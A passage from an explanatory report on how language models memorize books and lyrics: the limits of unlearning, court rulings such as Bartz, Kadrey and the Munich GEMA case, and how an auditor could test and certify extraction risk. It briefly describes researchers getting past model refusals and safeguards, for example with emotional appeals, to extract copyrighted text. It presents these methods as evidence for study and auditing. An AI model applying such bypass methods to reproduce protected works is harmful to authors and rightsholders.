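| Word overlap, English | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Word overlap, Dutch | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Style, English | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Style, Dutch | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Content, English | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Content, Dutch | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |

The scores are for the passages the model was meant to forget, and each range in the last column covers both languages. Unlearning eliminated exact copies and greatly reduced the other scores, but the style and content scores fell less than word overlap. Some outputs still scored as very similar or nearly identical on individual tests, especially for character and world-building. These outputs matter more to an author than the average score, because a single close retelling can be enough for a lawsuit.

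The gap between wording and story is less clear than it appears in the last column. In English, the model scored 0.21 on content before it had seen the passages and at most 0.10 higher after unlearning. Word overlap was similarly 0.06 to 0.08 above its own starting point. In Dutch, content ended up 0.19 to 0.27 above its starting point and word overlap only 0.07 to 0.09, so the evidence that some of the story remains after unlearning comes mostly from the Dutch results.

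Even there, the requests may explain some of the result, because they mentioned characters, settings or events from the passage, and a model could score points by repeating those. A fair baseline needs the same requests, but Scharrenberg and Sun say in one part of the paper that the untrained model got more abstract prompts and in another that it got identical ones. They also say a statistical test shows that the unlearned models had not returned to their original state, but the table they cite compares those models with the fully trained ones.

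The checks on GPT-5-nano were also limited, and no lawyers or literary scholars took part in them. The researchers wrote 50 pairs of texts with a known degree of similarity and had the model score each pair five times. In 237 of the 250 runs, the score was within 0.2 of the intended one. However, pairs that should have scored 0.8 averaged 0.64 to 0.74, so GPT-5-nano may understate close similarity.

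### The same story in other words

Despite those doubts, a model could pass every overlap test and still copy a story. Suppose the confession includes the line "I did not leave him alive", and the unlearned model writes "He was dead when I went". The only word the two lines share is "I". ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and here it would be one-sixth, or about 0.17. The unlearned models in the PSALM study averaged 0.15 to 0.20 on the two overlap measures that allow partial matches.

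If the model rewords every sentence of the novel, it can still keep the narrator, the widow, the missing page and the order in which the truth comes out. Word overlap would be about as low as if unlearning had removed the novel entirely. But the novel has thick copyright protection, so the retelling could still infringe.

PSALM would probably detect a copied central passage but would not give it special weight. Its plot test gives turning points only moderate weight, and none of its tests measures how much a passage matters to the book. It also compares passages of at most about 600 words, so it can't detect a plot copied across several chapters.

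Scharrenberg and Sun cite 2025 work by Jia and colleagues, who found that the usual tests overstate forgetting. A model could pass these tests on the text it was meant to forget and still reproduce material derived from that text, such as fan fiction.

### Does the text come back?

Developers and their customers often train a model further after its release, and this can undo unlearning. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) found that a very small amount of further training reversed standard unlearning of the *Harry Potter* books. Developers also compress models to make them cheaper to run, and the paper cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which compression recovered information a model had supposedly unlearned.

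Safeguards that discourage a model from reciting books are similarly fragile. Liu and colleagues report that, in one set of experiments, GPT-4o reproduced 2.5 to 10.8 times as much of the books after further training. Those figures include the five-word matches that Cooper disputes, but Cooper agrees that training on new data can reveal text a model memorized earlier.

Text that returns easily with further training was probably still in the weights. The inference is weaker if that training included the book, because the model might have learned the text again. A researcher could check by giving the same training to a model that had not previously been trained on the book. If only the unlearned model then reproduced the confession, unlearning had hidden it rather than removed it. By Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, the confession would still have been memorized after unlearning.

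Eldan and Russinovich suggest teaching a model again the knowledge it lost in unlearning. This is also further training, so a developer who does it should repeat the memorization tests afterwards.

### Famous lines and the knowledge around them

A model that had never been trained on the novel would still learn its most famous line from reviews and quotation pages. Perfect unlearning would therefore remove the confession, if it appeared only in the novel, but keep the famous line.

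Ghosal and colleagues built a model that behaves roughly this way with facts, training its 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Some of its internal units were active for every article, and each article also activated its own small selection from a separate pool. Facts that appeared in many articles tended to be stored in the shared units, and facts from one article in that article's selection. When the researchers switched off an article's selection, the model mostly lost the facts found only in that article and kept the shared ones, much like a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

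If quotations behave like facts, which nobody has tested, NPO would weaken the famous line along with the confession, and perhaps the model's knowledge of what critics have written about the book. The newer design would avoid that, but a developer has to build it in before training and know which documents belong to the novel, including any pirated copies.

An author might want the model to forget the famous line too. The developer would then have to add the reviews that quote it to the forget set, or remove the quotation from each one. If those reviews stayed in the retain set unchanged, training would try to raise and lower the line's probability at the same time. Even deleting exact copies and retraining might not be enough. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier research in which models completed some passages word for word without having seen that exact text in training.

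Removing the line would make the model less useful to some readers. A student writing about the novel's view of marriage has a good reason to ask for its best-known remark on the subject, and a critic may want to check a quotation. Zhang and colleagues found that after NPO, a model tended to answer questions about authors it had been trained to forget in fluent sentences with the wrong details, which is worse for a student than a refusal.

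In the PSALM study, outputs also looked less like quotation after unlearning. Scharrenberg and Sun point out that this could leave other similarities in place while weakening a developer's defence, since EU law permits some quotation.

### When unlearning is worth doing

The strongest argument for unlearning is that developers can't keep every protected passage out of the training data. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that licenses Reddit posts, some of which may copy protected work. The company might learn of this only after training, when retraining from scratch would cost far too much. Eldan and Russinovich's one-hour procedure lowered the model's scores on seven standard tests by at most 0.026 on a scale of 0 to 1, though none of those tests included a question about who wrote *Harry Potter*.

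Unlearning is most useful for works with thin copyright protection, such as news articles and political memoirs, because a model that has lost the wording but kept the facts is close to what the law requires. Stopping a model from reciting a novel word for word still prevents the copying that is easiest to prove and most likely to replace a purchase.

A developer could use unlearning for the weights that people download and a filter for text that the chatbot finds online.

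## What have courts made of memorization evidence?

So far, output filters have helped developers in court more than memorization measurements have hurt them. In June 2025, two federal judges in northern California ruled two days apart that training language models on books was fair use. One judge assumed that the models before him had memorized the books almost word for word, and the other found that those in his case could produce only snippets. Neither had to consider whether a model had output the most important part of a book. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied the "heart of the work" idea to a model's output.

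### Memorized books that no customer could read

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the fair use question in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). He counted four kinds of copy in training: a working copy of each book, a cleaned copy, a copy converted into tokens, and a "compressed" copy inside the finished model. The writers alleged the fourth kind, and Alsup assumed it existed without deciding whether it did. On that assumption, a model could have recited the books if asked.

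However, customers used the model only through Anthropic software that filtered both their prompts and the model's answers, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user.

The filter also mattered under the third factor. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the ruling, Alsup accepted that Anthropic had copied entire books and did not need any particular one. He still found the amount reasonable, because training takes a very large quantity of good writing and Anthropic had not revealed the copies to the public. A passage quoted in Wiggin's *Bartz v Anthropic*, a law firm's note, puts the first point bluntly: using any one work was "about as reasonable as the next". (The factor counted against Anthropic for the pirated books it kept in a permanent library.)

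On this reasoning, a passage's importance doesn't matter at the training stage, where developers copy whole books. A model could memorize all 180 words of the murder novel's confession without changing the outcome of the case, as long as the filter worked. Researchers have since bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to output nearly all of one book, so authors in a later case might make the allegation that was missing here.

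### Fifty tokens in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, mostly famous novelists, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta had trained the models further to stop them from repeating copyrighted text. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that no model produced more than 50 tokens from the authors' books, even when Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models repeat copyrighted text.

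The plaintiffs' expert did only slightly better. In 60% of her tests, she got 50 tokens out of the Llama model most prone to repeating text, and she testified that it could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read them.

That finding shaped his view of the third factor. Meta had copied every book in full, but Chhabria thought this was reasonable because a whole book does more to train a model than half of one. He also doubted that the amount mattered much in this case, because if the model won't output any meaningful part of a book, copying less of the book would not make the model less of a substitute for it. He cited an appeals court's view that the relevant amount is what the copier makes available to the public.

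Under the fourth factor, market harm, he compared Llama with the Google Books search tool, which had shown researchers up to 16% of a book in scattered snippets without losing its fair use defence. He added in a footnote that a coherent block of 16% would raise a different question, and that even a small portion may be significant if it is the heart of the work "or otherwise qualitatively important". He did not consider which 50 tokens the experts had recovered.

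Chhabria treats tokens as words and punctuation marks, and later shortens the 50-token figure to "50 words". The usual estimate is about 37 words, which would still be enough for most of the Nixon quotations in the Ford case. The ruling's description of the tests doesn't say how long the experts let the models run, and a test that stops at 50 tokens can't show whether the model would have continued. The ruling also doesn't say how the authors' expert chose her passages, so nobody can convert her 60% into a share of any book.

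The 200-book study later recovered most of "The Case for Reparations", by the plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates, from its first sentence. Neither side's expert had reported a similar result. The researchers used a version of Llama that was not a chatbot, and Meta's extra training may have had more effect on the versions the experts tested. The study's results for most of the other plaintiffs' books are closer to what the judge was told.

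Chhabria's ruling binds only the thirteen authors, and he wrote that they had made the wrong arguments. He thought a better one was that Llama could flood the market with competing books, an argument that doesn't depend on memorization. So *Kadrey* shows that 50 tokens of unspecified text did not help these authors, not that 50 tokens can never be enough.

### What reaches the public

A month earlier, in its May 2025 report on AI training, the Copyright Office had taken a related position. It counted the copying of entire works against developers, but thought the third factor should weigh less heavily against them if effective limits keep a model from outputting protected text. The report doesn't bind judges, and it leaves open what counts as an effective limit. A filter that blocks only long matches could still let a short central passage through.

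Non-parties are now arguing about how to test outputs in the largest American case, the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that whether a use is transformative depends on outputs "under realistic conditions". In Sag's view, copying that never communicates an author's expression to a new audience is fair unless it causes significant market harm. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, replies in its own brief that training is not transformative and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.

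Sag's standard would make much of the extraction research less persuasive in court, since few people type in 50 tokens of a novel to get the next 50. The standard would help a developer less if its chatbot gave the murder novel's confession to a reader who just asked how the book ends.

OpenAI has produced evidence about ordinary use. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), from PayAuthors, a website that tracks these lawsuits, summarizes a brief that OpenAI filed on 23 October. OpenAI says that its expert examined 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction. It also says that the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. The publishers had asked Stein to rule only on training. They argue more generally that OpenAI copied their work without a licence to build products that compete with it.

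We can't tell from a count of 24 which passages the models reproduced, or whether any of them was the paragraph that made an article worth reading. OpenAI also distinguishes what its models learned in training from the current articles its web-browsing feature finds. This matters because text that a chatbot copies from a page it has just opened is not evidence of memorization.

The same brief relies on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, and argues that OpenAI's case differs from that of Ross Intelligence, which trained a legal research tool on the headnotes of its competitor Thomson Reuters. A trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defence, mainly because the tool was a market substitute. A federal appeals court ruled in that case in September 2026, so rulings on training no longer come only from trial judges. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein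 accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November and had not yet decided whether training was fair use. His earlier decision on summaries of novels did not rule on fair use.

### Why song lyrics are a harder case

A chorus can be both very short and the best-known part of a song. Suppose a 240-word song includes a 30-word chorus sung three times. A chatbot that prints the chorus once has output an eighth of the lyric, or three-eighths if the researcher counts every place where those words occur. A developer would find it hard to call either share negligible.

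Yet the usual test would miss this chorus, because thirty words is about 40 tokens and the test requires at least 50. Also, if the prompt includes the first chorus, a model can produce the second by copying it, even if the song was not in its training data. A fair test would check whether the model reproduces the first chorus and compare the result with choruses from songs released after training, since stock phrases about love and leaving are easy to guess.

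Music publishers from Universal, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs. In the motion described in PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they say that Anthropic copied all 499 lyrics in training and that Claude reproduced them on request. They say Claude also produced distorted versions and substitutes. They argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are different because the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown any infringing output. They also say that Anthropic added copyright safeguards only after the publishers sued.

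Anthropic disputes this. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), it says the lyrics were part of a mass of web text, that it has long had safeguards against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs at issue. It also argues that the person who types the prompt is the direct infringer.

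According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers argue in their reply that Anthropic's safeguards count against it, because a company that can block lyrics controls what Claude outputs. They add that Anthropic has undermined its own defence by saying it has no particular need for their lyrics, since a copier needs some justification for taking a particular work.

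That argument has some force under the third factor. The 2 Live Crew parody needed Roy Orbison's opening line so that listeners would recognize its target. If Anthropic could have trained Claude just as well on other text, it didn't need any one chorus. But Alsup drew the opposite conclusion from a similar fact in *Bartz*, because he considered whether training required a large amount of text, not whether it required each work.

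Judge Eumi Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she appeared open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use. She had not ruled by late October. If she adopts that view, she may have to decide whether it covers a mash-up that changes a song's verses but keeps its famous chorus, the part people remember. A user who requests a mash-up for fun may also lack a parodist's reason for keeping the most recognizable part.

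### The Munich ruling

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that ChatGPT's outputs infringed copyright and that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics.

The prompts simply asked for a song's lyrics, and the judges held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. They found the lyrics too long and complex for a model to have produced by chance. It did not matter to them that the weights hold only probabilities, since the lyrics could be recovered. Lemley and Cooper report that the decision is under appeal. In the same month as the Munich decision, an English judge reached the contrary result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, finding that an image generator's weights did not store its training images.

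The Munich judges' reasoning on chance works well for a full verse but much less well for a 10-word hook, which a model might produce without copying it. Under *Infopaq*, the hook would only have to be original to be protected, but the songwriter would still have to prove that the model had copied it.

### When does a model contain a copy?

American law has not settled the question the Munich court answered about weights. The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed", or stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper point out that the definition contradicts itself. Read literally, it counts a work as fixed only if the author authorized the fixation, which would mean no infringing copy could exist. Courts have ignored this problem for decades, so Lemley and Cooper look to earlier technologies for guidance.

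They compare a computer file with a word processor by how much the user has to supply. Someone can retrieve a file by giving its name. Microsoft Word contains every letter in *Hamlet*, but a user can get the play out only by typing it in. They also discuss *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates planets as the player arrives, and think a court would probably say that a planet nobody has visited is not yet in the game.

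Language models can resemble any of these, depending on the work:

| How the text comes out | Example | Does the model contain a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably, from a short prompt | The first *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B | Probably |
| Only after hundreds or thousands of attempts | Books the model has memorized more weakly | Probably not |
| Not at all, even after thousands of attempts | *Sandman Slim* | No |

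In the middle row, Lemley and Cooper reason that if 999 of 1,000 outputs are new text, nobody would say the model had stored those 999 beforehand, so it seems odd to say it had stored the one that happens to match a book. They compare what the model holds to a set of ingredients.

They admit that the line is hard to draw. A passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while every alternative has a probability of one in 100 million. Someone sampling from the model would rarely see the passage, but a search for the most probable text may return it every time. Whether the model contains a copy would then depend on the method used to extract it. Their test would also give different answers as extraction techniques improve, even though the weights stay the same.

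The functional test would probably lead to the same result that the Munich judges reached, because a simple request was enough to make the model output the lyrics.

Some critics of the test think it finds too few copies. The Copyright Office reasons that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is fixed too. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no cases for this. Cooper's earlier definition with Grimmelmann is also broader than the test, but it describes memorization, and Cooper now accepts that a model can memorize a work without holding a copy of it in the legal sense.

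Other opponents would prefer courts to judge only a model's outputs, not its weights. Haviv and colleagues take this view, and the law professor Oren Bracha has made a similar argument. Lemley and Cooper favor this approach as policy and would even delete the word "reproduced" from the definition, so that only copies people can perceive would count. But they doubt that it is the law today, because courts have protected unpublished letters, and the same definition of "fixed" governs both protection and infringement. They also reject Haviv and colleagues' suggestion that memorized text is usually generic or weakly protected, citing many creative works that models have reproduced.

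If weights contain a copy, every download of an open model makes another copy, so Meta could face greater liability than a company that keeps its weights private. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for that difference. Besides money, copyright owners could seek the destruction of models, as *The New York Times* has done for all models that incorporate its work.

A developer whose model contains a copy in its weights might still escape liability. If the text never appears in outputs, Lemley and Cooper think the copy is likely to be transformative for the same reasons as training, although a commercial model is in a weaker position than a training dataset. They also suggest that some copies may be *de minimis* (too trivial to infringe). Courts have applied this rule to artworks that appear briefly in the background of a film, considering both how noticeable the work is and how much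 of it appears. Text that nobody can practically extract might qualify by analogy. Lemley and Cooper say a short passage might too, though they note research showing that the defence usually fails.

The short-passage version fits poorly with the idea that a work has a heart. The test in an older appeals court decision that they cite is whether the copier took enough to "sensibly diminish the value of the original", and copying the murder novel's 180-word ending could meet it.

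## What could an audit certify?

A court can't decide whether 180 copied words are too trivial to matter without knowing whether the model outputs them. Suppose the murder novel's author and the developer hire an independent auditor to find out. What the auditor can certify depends on how strong a claim the two parties want and what the developer lets the auditor see.

| Claim | What the auditor needs | Who could check it | How far evidence can support it |
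|---|---|---|---|
| The model outputs this passage with probability *p*, given this prompt and these settings | The weights, or an interface that returns token probabilities | Anyone, for an open-weight model | Exactly |
| The model did not output it in *n* attempts | An ordinary interface and a record of the prompts | Anyone, while that version is available | Up to a limit that depends on *n* |
| Users rarely receive such text | A random sample of conversations, and a definition of "such text" | The developer, or outsiders with a court order | As an average, not for one book |
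| No prompt could produce the passage | A mathematical guarantee about how the developer trained the model | Someone who can inspect the training data and code | Only under conditions that large models don't meet |
| The heart of the work is safe | Labelled passages, everything above and a legal judgement | Nobody, by measurement alone | Not as a test result |

### Testing one passage

With an open-weight model, the auditor can calculate the extraction probability exactly, but the result applies only to the prompt used. A passage that scores 2% with one prompt could score 0.01% or 60% with another.

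With a commercial chatbot, the auditor usually has to ask many times and count. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of *n* misses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that *n* misses leave plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 1,000 attempts without a hit, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If 100,000 readers then asked the same question, 300 of them might receive the confession. The auditor would need three million attempts without a hit, for a single prompt and passage, to lower this limit to one in a million.

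The attempts also have to be independent, which rules out greedy decoding, where 1,000 repeats amount to one attempt.

*Copyright Detective* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool that does this kind of repeated testing. The user pastes in a passage or uploads a whole document, and the program repeatedly asks a chatbot to continue the text and scores each answer against the original. It needs only the chatbot's ordinary answers, so an author could use it without the developer's help.

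In one experiment, researchers asked several models 1,000 times each for the first 300 words of the first *Harry Potter* book. Kimi K2's answers ranged from no overlap with the text to a perfect match, so an auditor who asked only once could easily have missed the copying.

GPT-4o mini never scored above about 0.1 out of 1 in that experiment, and the researchers cite it as an example of a "genuinely safe" model. But they also asked it for the first 100 words of *The Hobbit*, using emotional appeals to get past its refusals, and many of the scores clustered around 0.7. Although the experiments used different books, the second result is reason enough not to call the model safe. An auditor could fairly have written that GPT-4o mini did not recite the *Harry Potter* opening when asked plainly 1,000 times.

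The tool mainly detects verbatim copying, and the researchers leave infringement to each country's law. It also has no setting for how important a passage is. An auditor would have to choose the passages and run the same test on recent books as negative controls.

### What a sample of conversations shows

A developer may prefer to make a claim about ordinary users. In the best-known example, OpenAI found 24 verbatim matches in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million. A count of 24 has a 95% interval of about 15 to 36, so the underlying rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. That interval covers only sampling error, and other uncertainties are much larger.

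The rate depends on what counts as a match. OpenAI reports that the longest verbatim matches the experts identified were 29 and 43 words. The 29-word match falls below the usual 50-token minimum. The rates from the publishers' experts range from 0.02 to 1.1 per million. At the lowest rate, 20 million conversations would contain 0.4 of a match, so that expert must have divided by a larger total. None of these figures includes retellings.

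The sample may also differ from what users did. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers suing OpenAI, allege that the company made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. A proposed order in the Southern District of New York's *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) records the court's hypothetical that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their chats. If they did, the retained conversations would include too few of those chats.

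Outsiders can rarely check any of this. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI offered to run its own search for relevant conversations, but the court ordered it to hand over the whole sample. An individual novelist would struggle to get the same access.

The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. While resisting that order, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations contained relevant information, which is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. If all 24 matches were among them, 2% to 12% of the relevant conversations contained copied text. This range is rough because it combines one side's early estimate with the other side's later count, but someone who asks ChatGPT about an article would find it more useful than the rate of 1.2 per million across all conversations.

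### Why the sample can't clear one book

The publishers' claims cover more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The sample contains 24 matches in total, so nearly all of those works have none. An author whose work had no matches could not tell whether the model refuses to recite it or nobody in the sample had asked.

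Suppose 10 of the 20 million conversations were about the murder novel's ending, and the chatbot recites the confession to one in five people who ask. The chance that none of the 10 received it is 0.8 to the 10th power, or about 11%. The auditor could therefore find nothing, even though in every billion conversations about 500 people would ask and about 100 would get the confession. Ten conversations without the confession rule out only recitation rates above 26%, at 95% confidence.

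OpenAI's expert also ran a test better suited to individual works. He chose 710 of the publishers' works at random, submitted prompts about them, and found no copied text in more than 68,000 outputs, an average of 96 per work. By the rule of three, the rate of copying for any one of those works could still be about 3%. By the same rule, up to 0.4% of all 10.8 million works, or about 45,000, might still produce a match under the same prompts.

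These are upper limits, and the true figures may be far lower. The test is good evidence that ordinary prompts seldom extract these works, most of which are news articles.

### Worst cases and lower bounds

Researchers who attack a model are looking for something else, the worst that a determined person could make it do. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, warns lawyers not to treat the results as averages. Carlini, a computer scientist who led several of the first extraction studies, gives three reasons:

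- The studies look for private information, such as phone numbers and photographs of faces, and not for creative writing or art.
- They use prompts designed to make a model fail.
- They report the least that a model has memorized, because the researchers stop once they have proved their point.

Lawyers on both sides have ignored these limits. In a study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Carlini's team checked only 1,800 candidates by hand and found that 600 were memorized. Some people cite the study as proof that language models memorize only 600 training examples out of billions.

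In a case about image generators, one filing compared 109 copied images with the 175 million images that researchers had generated. Carlini explains that the researchers had tested 350,000 training images and generated 500 pictures for each. Dividing 109 by 350,000 gives 0.03%, which is 500 times the rate the filing implied. Carlini thinks even the corrected figure could mislead, since the study wasn't designed to find copyrighted work.

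A plaintiff can misuse the same research. Almost all the text that Carlini's team extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate from many websites, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT reproduces novels. Carlini advises lawyers to collect their own evidence about the works and the model in their case.

An audit can include an attack, provided the report describes it in full. Haviv and colleagues point out that Getty Images got an image generator to reproduce its trademark by copying the exact structure of real Getty captions. A reader who sees only the output can't tell how much of the result came from the prompt.

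### What a mathematical guarantee can promise

No number of failed attempts can prove that every possible prompt would fail, so computer scientists have tried to design training methods that come with a proof. An auditor would check the training data and code instead of the outputs.

The oldest idea comes from privacy research. A training method is *differentially private* if removing any one document from the data would barely change the result. For any set of outputs *E*, such as every text that contains the confession,

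$$\Pr[E \mid \text{all the data}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[E \mid \text{data without that document}] + \delta$$

The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values give stronger protection. With ε = 5 and, for simplicity, δ = 0, the real model is at most about 148 times as likely to write the confession as a model that had never seen the novel. If that model's probability is 10⁻³⁰, the real model's is still negligible.

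Repeated quotations undo this protection. If ten web pages quote the novel's remark about marriage, an auditor has to remove all ten to get a model that never saw it. Each removal can change the remark's probability by another factor of 148, for a total factor of about 5 × 10²¹. If the model that never saw the remark gave it a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the limit would be above 100% and rule out nothing. The confession would keep its protection as long as it appeared in only one document.

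*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a guarantee designed for copyright, called *near access-freeness*. It compares the model with a "safe" model trained without a given protected work. For every protected work and every prompt, the model may be at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output, where *k* is the permitted difference in bits.

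Their simplest method works like this:

1. Split the training data in two, so that each work is in only one half.
2. Train a separate model on each half.
3. For every possible output, take the lower of the two models' probabilities.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model that saw the murder novel gives the confession a 50% chance, and the other gives it a chance of 10⁻³⁰. The combined model uses the lower value, 10⁻³⁰, which rescaling might double. But pages that quote the marriage remark would be in both halves of the training data. If both models give the remark a 50% chance, the lower value is also 50%, and the combined model will often recite it. Vyas and colleagues assume that a work appears in one data point, or in a small known number of them, and suggest removing duplicates or grouping data by author. The usual deduplication methods would miss these short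 quotations.

Differential privacy limits what a model's weights can contain, while near access-freeness limits only its outputs. A model could therefore satisfy near access-freeness with an entire novel stored in its weights.

Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that near access-freeness can still allow verbatim copying. In one construction, a prompt that describes only the unprotected ideas of a book makes the model output the whole text. In another, each answer leaks a little of the training data, and a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it. Cohen built these models to break the definition, so they don't show that realistic models would fail this way, and Cohen accepts that the method may still be useful in practice.

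Cohen's own definition borrows from the "clean room", in which engineers build a compatible product without seeing the original. Imagine a user working with a model trained without the novel or anything derived from it, and let β be the chance that this user would still produce something substantially similar to a protected work. The guarantee is that with the real model, the same user's risk of copying is at most some small κ. For differentially private training with a negligible δ, Cohen proves that

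$$\kappa \approx e^{\varepsilon} N \beta$$

where *N* is the number of copyrighted works that the data gives access to. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, someone who will accept a 10% risk for a wedding toast needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A famous novelist who will accept only one chance in a billion needs 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen gives about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which seem to leave out the factor of 148.) Cohen guesses that a careful person could achieve 10⁻⁶ or perhaps 10⁻⁹, so the theorem might just cover the toast but not the novel.

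The proof also requires a "golden" dataset, in which no work's protected expression appears in more than one item. A single review that quotes the murder novel breaks that condition if the novel is also in the data. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, which might be enough to adapt an existing model, is feasible but expensive. Cohen calls the idea "hopeless" for training a large model from scratch. Also, no one can verify that a user is as careful as the theorem assumes.

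How often a work appears in the training data would be easier to audit. Cohen suggests that the developer should pay for infringement when the copied work appears there too often. Experts with access to the data could count the copies, and the count would determine who is responsible without an inquiry into the user's state of mind.

### What the EU code asks for

Developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they meet the copyright duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and it took effect on 2 August (European Parliament, 2026).

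The third draft asked for "reasonable efforts" to limit memorization that leads a model to produce infringing outputs repeatedly, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. Communia (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, notes that the final version no longer has a measure on memorization in the model itself.

The final text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, concerns outputs. Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to say in the documentation that such uses are prohibited. These promises apply even when another company builds the model into its own product.

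The code sets no minimum length, error rate or number of test prompts, so an auditor can't certify compliance by comparing a score with a threshold. It also states that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law. A filter that blocks only long matches could let through extracts as short as the 11 words in *Infopaq*.

The most useful part of the code for an author is its complaints procedure. Signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and deal with complaints that are "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A novelist's complaint should meet that standard if it includes the prompts, the outputs and the results of the controls.

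### An example of an audit report

The auditor might deliver the following for the murder novel. The developer has not released the weights but has provided a test interface without the output filter. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the dates of testing, with web search off |
| Passages | The 180-word confession, the four scenes before it, the 30-word remark about marriage and ten ordinary passages |
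| Labels | Three readers and a copyright lawyer chose the passages before any testing; all four picked the confession, but they disagreed about one of the scenes |
| Prompts | 20 ordinary questions about the ending, and the 50 tokens that precede each passage, all printed in an appendix |
| Settings | Temperature 1, with up to 400 tokens of output |
| Definition of a hit | The whole passage, with at most five edits in every 50 tokens; the auditor reads each hit for changes that reverse its meaning |
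| Controls | Matching passages from 99 crime novels published after the model's training data ended |
| Retellings | 1,000 new murder stories, which two readers check for plot details fixed in advance, and 1,000 more from a model older than the novel |

The main results would fit in a second table:

| Test | Filter | Hits | Plausible rate | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confession, ordinary questions | On | 0 of 3,000 | Up to 0.1% | No hits |
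| Confession, 50-token prefix | Off | 12 of 1,000 | 0.6% to 2.1% | No hits |
| Marriage remark, 50-token prefix | Off | 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | No hits |
| Missing diary page and confession to the widow, in new stories | On | 40 of 1,000 | 2.9% to 5.4% | 0 of 1,000 from the older model |

The auditor could certify that the model has memorized the confession, with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, because none of the 99 comparable control novels produced a hit. The auditor could also certify that the filtered product did not output the confession in 3,000 attempts. The 0.1% limit applies to the 20 questions together. Each question got only 150 attempts, so the rate for any one question could be as high as 2%.

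The last row would worry the novelist most, since the filter evidently doesn't stop the model from reusing the plot. A lawyer would still have to decide whether the shared details are protected expression.

The report should end with the claims the auditor declines to make:

- That no prompt could get the confession past the filter. The auditor tried 20 questions, and other people will try different ones.
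- That users rarely receive the confession. The auditor saw no conversation logs.
- That the model learned the marriage remark from the novel. Dozens of websites quote it.
- That the weights are, or are not, a copy of the novel in the legal sense.
- That the next version will behave in the same way.
- That the heart of the novel is safe. The auditor tested the passages that four people chose, and a court might choose others or decide that the retold plot matters more than any of them.
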